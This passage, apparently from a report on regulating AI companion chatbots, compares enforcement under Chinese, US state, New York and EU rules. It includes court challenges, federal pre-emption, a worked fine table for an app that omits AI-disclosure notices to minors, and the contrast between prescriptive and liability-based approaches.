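In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas are part of a wider investigation of AI safety and privacy, so they are not evidence of a case about companions. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It usually obtains an order first and seeks penalties if the company violates that order.

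### Court challenges and federal pre-emption

Most of the companion laws start in 2027, so there has been little time for First Amendment cases against them. The closest major ruling concerns California's law on addictive social media feeds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of that law stand, blocked a rule on displaying "likes", and found it was too early to rule on age checks, which had not yet begun.

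That ruling matters because SB 1119 borrows its fallback method of determining age from the same law. A successful challenge to those checks could weaken the protections for children who use chatbots. Gluck points out that the California and Washington companion laws each have a clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. Oregon's has no such clause, although a court might still preserve the rest.

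Federal law could also override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety.

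An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Whether the exception for child safety covers laws such as New York's, whose notices also protect adults, is also open to dispute. According to IAPP, one bill in the House's KIDS Act package would create a federal standard with disclosures, breaks after three hours and mental health safeguards. Washington State could lose its hourly notices and Oregon its $1,000 damages if Congress made such a standard replace state rules, but the states could keep both if it were only a minimum.

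### Fines and lawsuits in the European Union

The AI Act has two levels of fine that matter for companion apps. A company that breaks the ban on manipulation can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company that fails to tell users they are talking to AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3%. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, which probably include many companion startups.

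In the EU, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that companion apps run on, and the 2026 amendment also made it responsible for many products that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office might therefore supervise a major developer's assistant, while a national authority supervises a small companion app that rents the same model.

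Users can complain to a national authority under the EU AI Act, but the Act gives them no right to damages. They may be able to seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive allows compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user with a diagnosed illness could seek damages if a defective companion chatbot caused it, but ordinary loneliness or attachment would not be enough.

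### An app that omits a notice to 2,000 minors

Suppose a companion app with 150,000 monthly users fails for 30 days to tell 2,000 minors that they are talking to AI. The company knows their ages, and they all live in the jurisdiction whose law is being applied. Each minor paid $20 for a subscription and can prove that the missing notice caused the loss. The company is small, with an annual turnover of €3 million. Each minor counts as one violation unless the law counts violations differently.

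| Regime | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft | No fine of its own | 0 yuan |
| Chinese final measures | One fine, if the company refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious | 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) |
| Chinese final measures, if harm to life or health results | One fine | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| California, SB 243 | 2,000 × $1,000 | $2 million |
| California, SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 | 2,000 × $5,000 if negligent; 2,000 × $15,000 if intentional | $10 million; $30 million |
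| Oregon, from 1 January 2027 | 2,000 × $1,000 | $2 million |
| Washington, private suits, from 1 January 2027 | 2,000 × $20, tripled | $120,000 |
| Washington, attorney general, from 1 January 2027 | 2,000 × $7,500 | $15 million |
| New York | 30 days × $15,000 | $450,000 |
| AI Act | 3% of €3 million | €90,000 |

The table leaves out legal fees and penalties under other laws. It also assumes that EU law required the notice, although a company could argue that the chatbot was obviously artificial. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would face a penalty of up to €30 million in the EU.

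The results depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If each minor missed ten required notices and each omission counted separately, the maximum under SB 243 would rise from $2 million to $20 million. The company would probably owe far less, because few of the 2,000 minors would sue and many could not show that the missing notice had harmed them. Washington's attorney general can act without waiting for users to sue, and so may be a greater threat to this company than its users are.

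China does not multiply the fine by the number of affected minors. If 2,000 minors were affected, a fine of 200,000 yuan would come to 100 yuan per minor. If the company restored the notice as soon as the regulator asked and the case was not serious, it might receive only a warning.

An order to stop the service could cost a company much more than a fine. For an app with 150,000 monthly users, a one-month suspension would cost more than the maximum fine if the app normally earns over 1.33 yuan per user each month. Some users would also move to another app and never return. Larger companies have even less reason to worry about the fine. Beijing Daily reports that Xingye and its overseas version earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $69,000 a day, so a $30,000 fine would be less than half a day's revenue.

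### Whether China prescribes and America sues

Singer and Sheehan write that American state laws rely on liability and leave companies some freedom in how they reduce risks, whereas China prescribes technical measures and supervises companies centrally. Chinese scholars describe China's approach similarly. Chen Zihan (陈姿含, 2026) writes in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* that the measures impose duties in advance instead of waiting to remedy harm. In Fudan University's interview, Xin describes a system of accountability centred on administrative regulation.

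The contrast between detailed Chinese rules and flexible American ones enforced through lawsuits fits the crisis provisions of California's SB 243 well, since California lets an operator design much of its own protocol and lets injured users sue. It fits Washington poorly, because that state gives operators more detailed instructions than the Chinese measures do on how often to show a notice and which emotional appeals to keep away from minors, and enforces them partly through private suits. New York also specifies how often to show a notice (every three hours) but leaves enforcement to a public official.

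China's rules can be open-ended too. Providers must take "necessary measures" when a user is in danger, and for now they must decide for themselves what counts as excessive dependence. Injured users can also bring ordinary civil claims in Chinese courts, and prosecutors can sue in the public interest when a company harms minors.

How precisely a law tells companies what to do therefore does not depend on who enforces it. Timing is the more reliable difference. China requires every provider to report to a regulator at launch, while most of the American laws leave the authorities to investigate later. California is moving towards the Chinese practice with SB 1119's risk assessments and audits, although it will rely on private auditors and continue to allow lawsuits.

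Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals, and prescriptive rules for larger threats. The suicide cases give this some support, because a family can identify a death, find the conversations and ask a court to examine them. Emotional dependence is harder to litigate because it develops over months, often without a clear date of injury, and a dependent user may be especially unwilling to sue the companion's maker. A regulator that tests products before and after release has a better chance of noticing dependence, if it has a usable standard to test them against.
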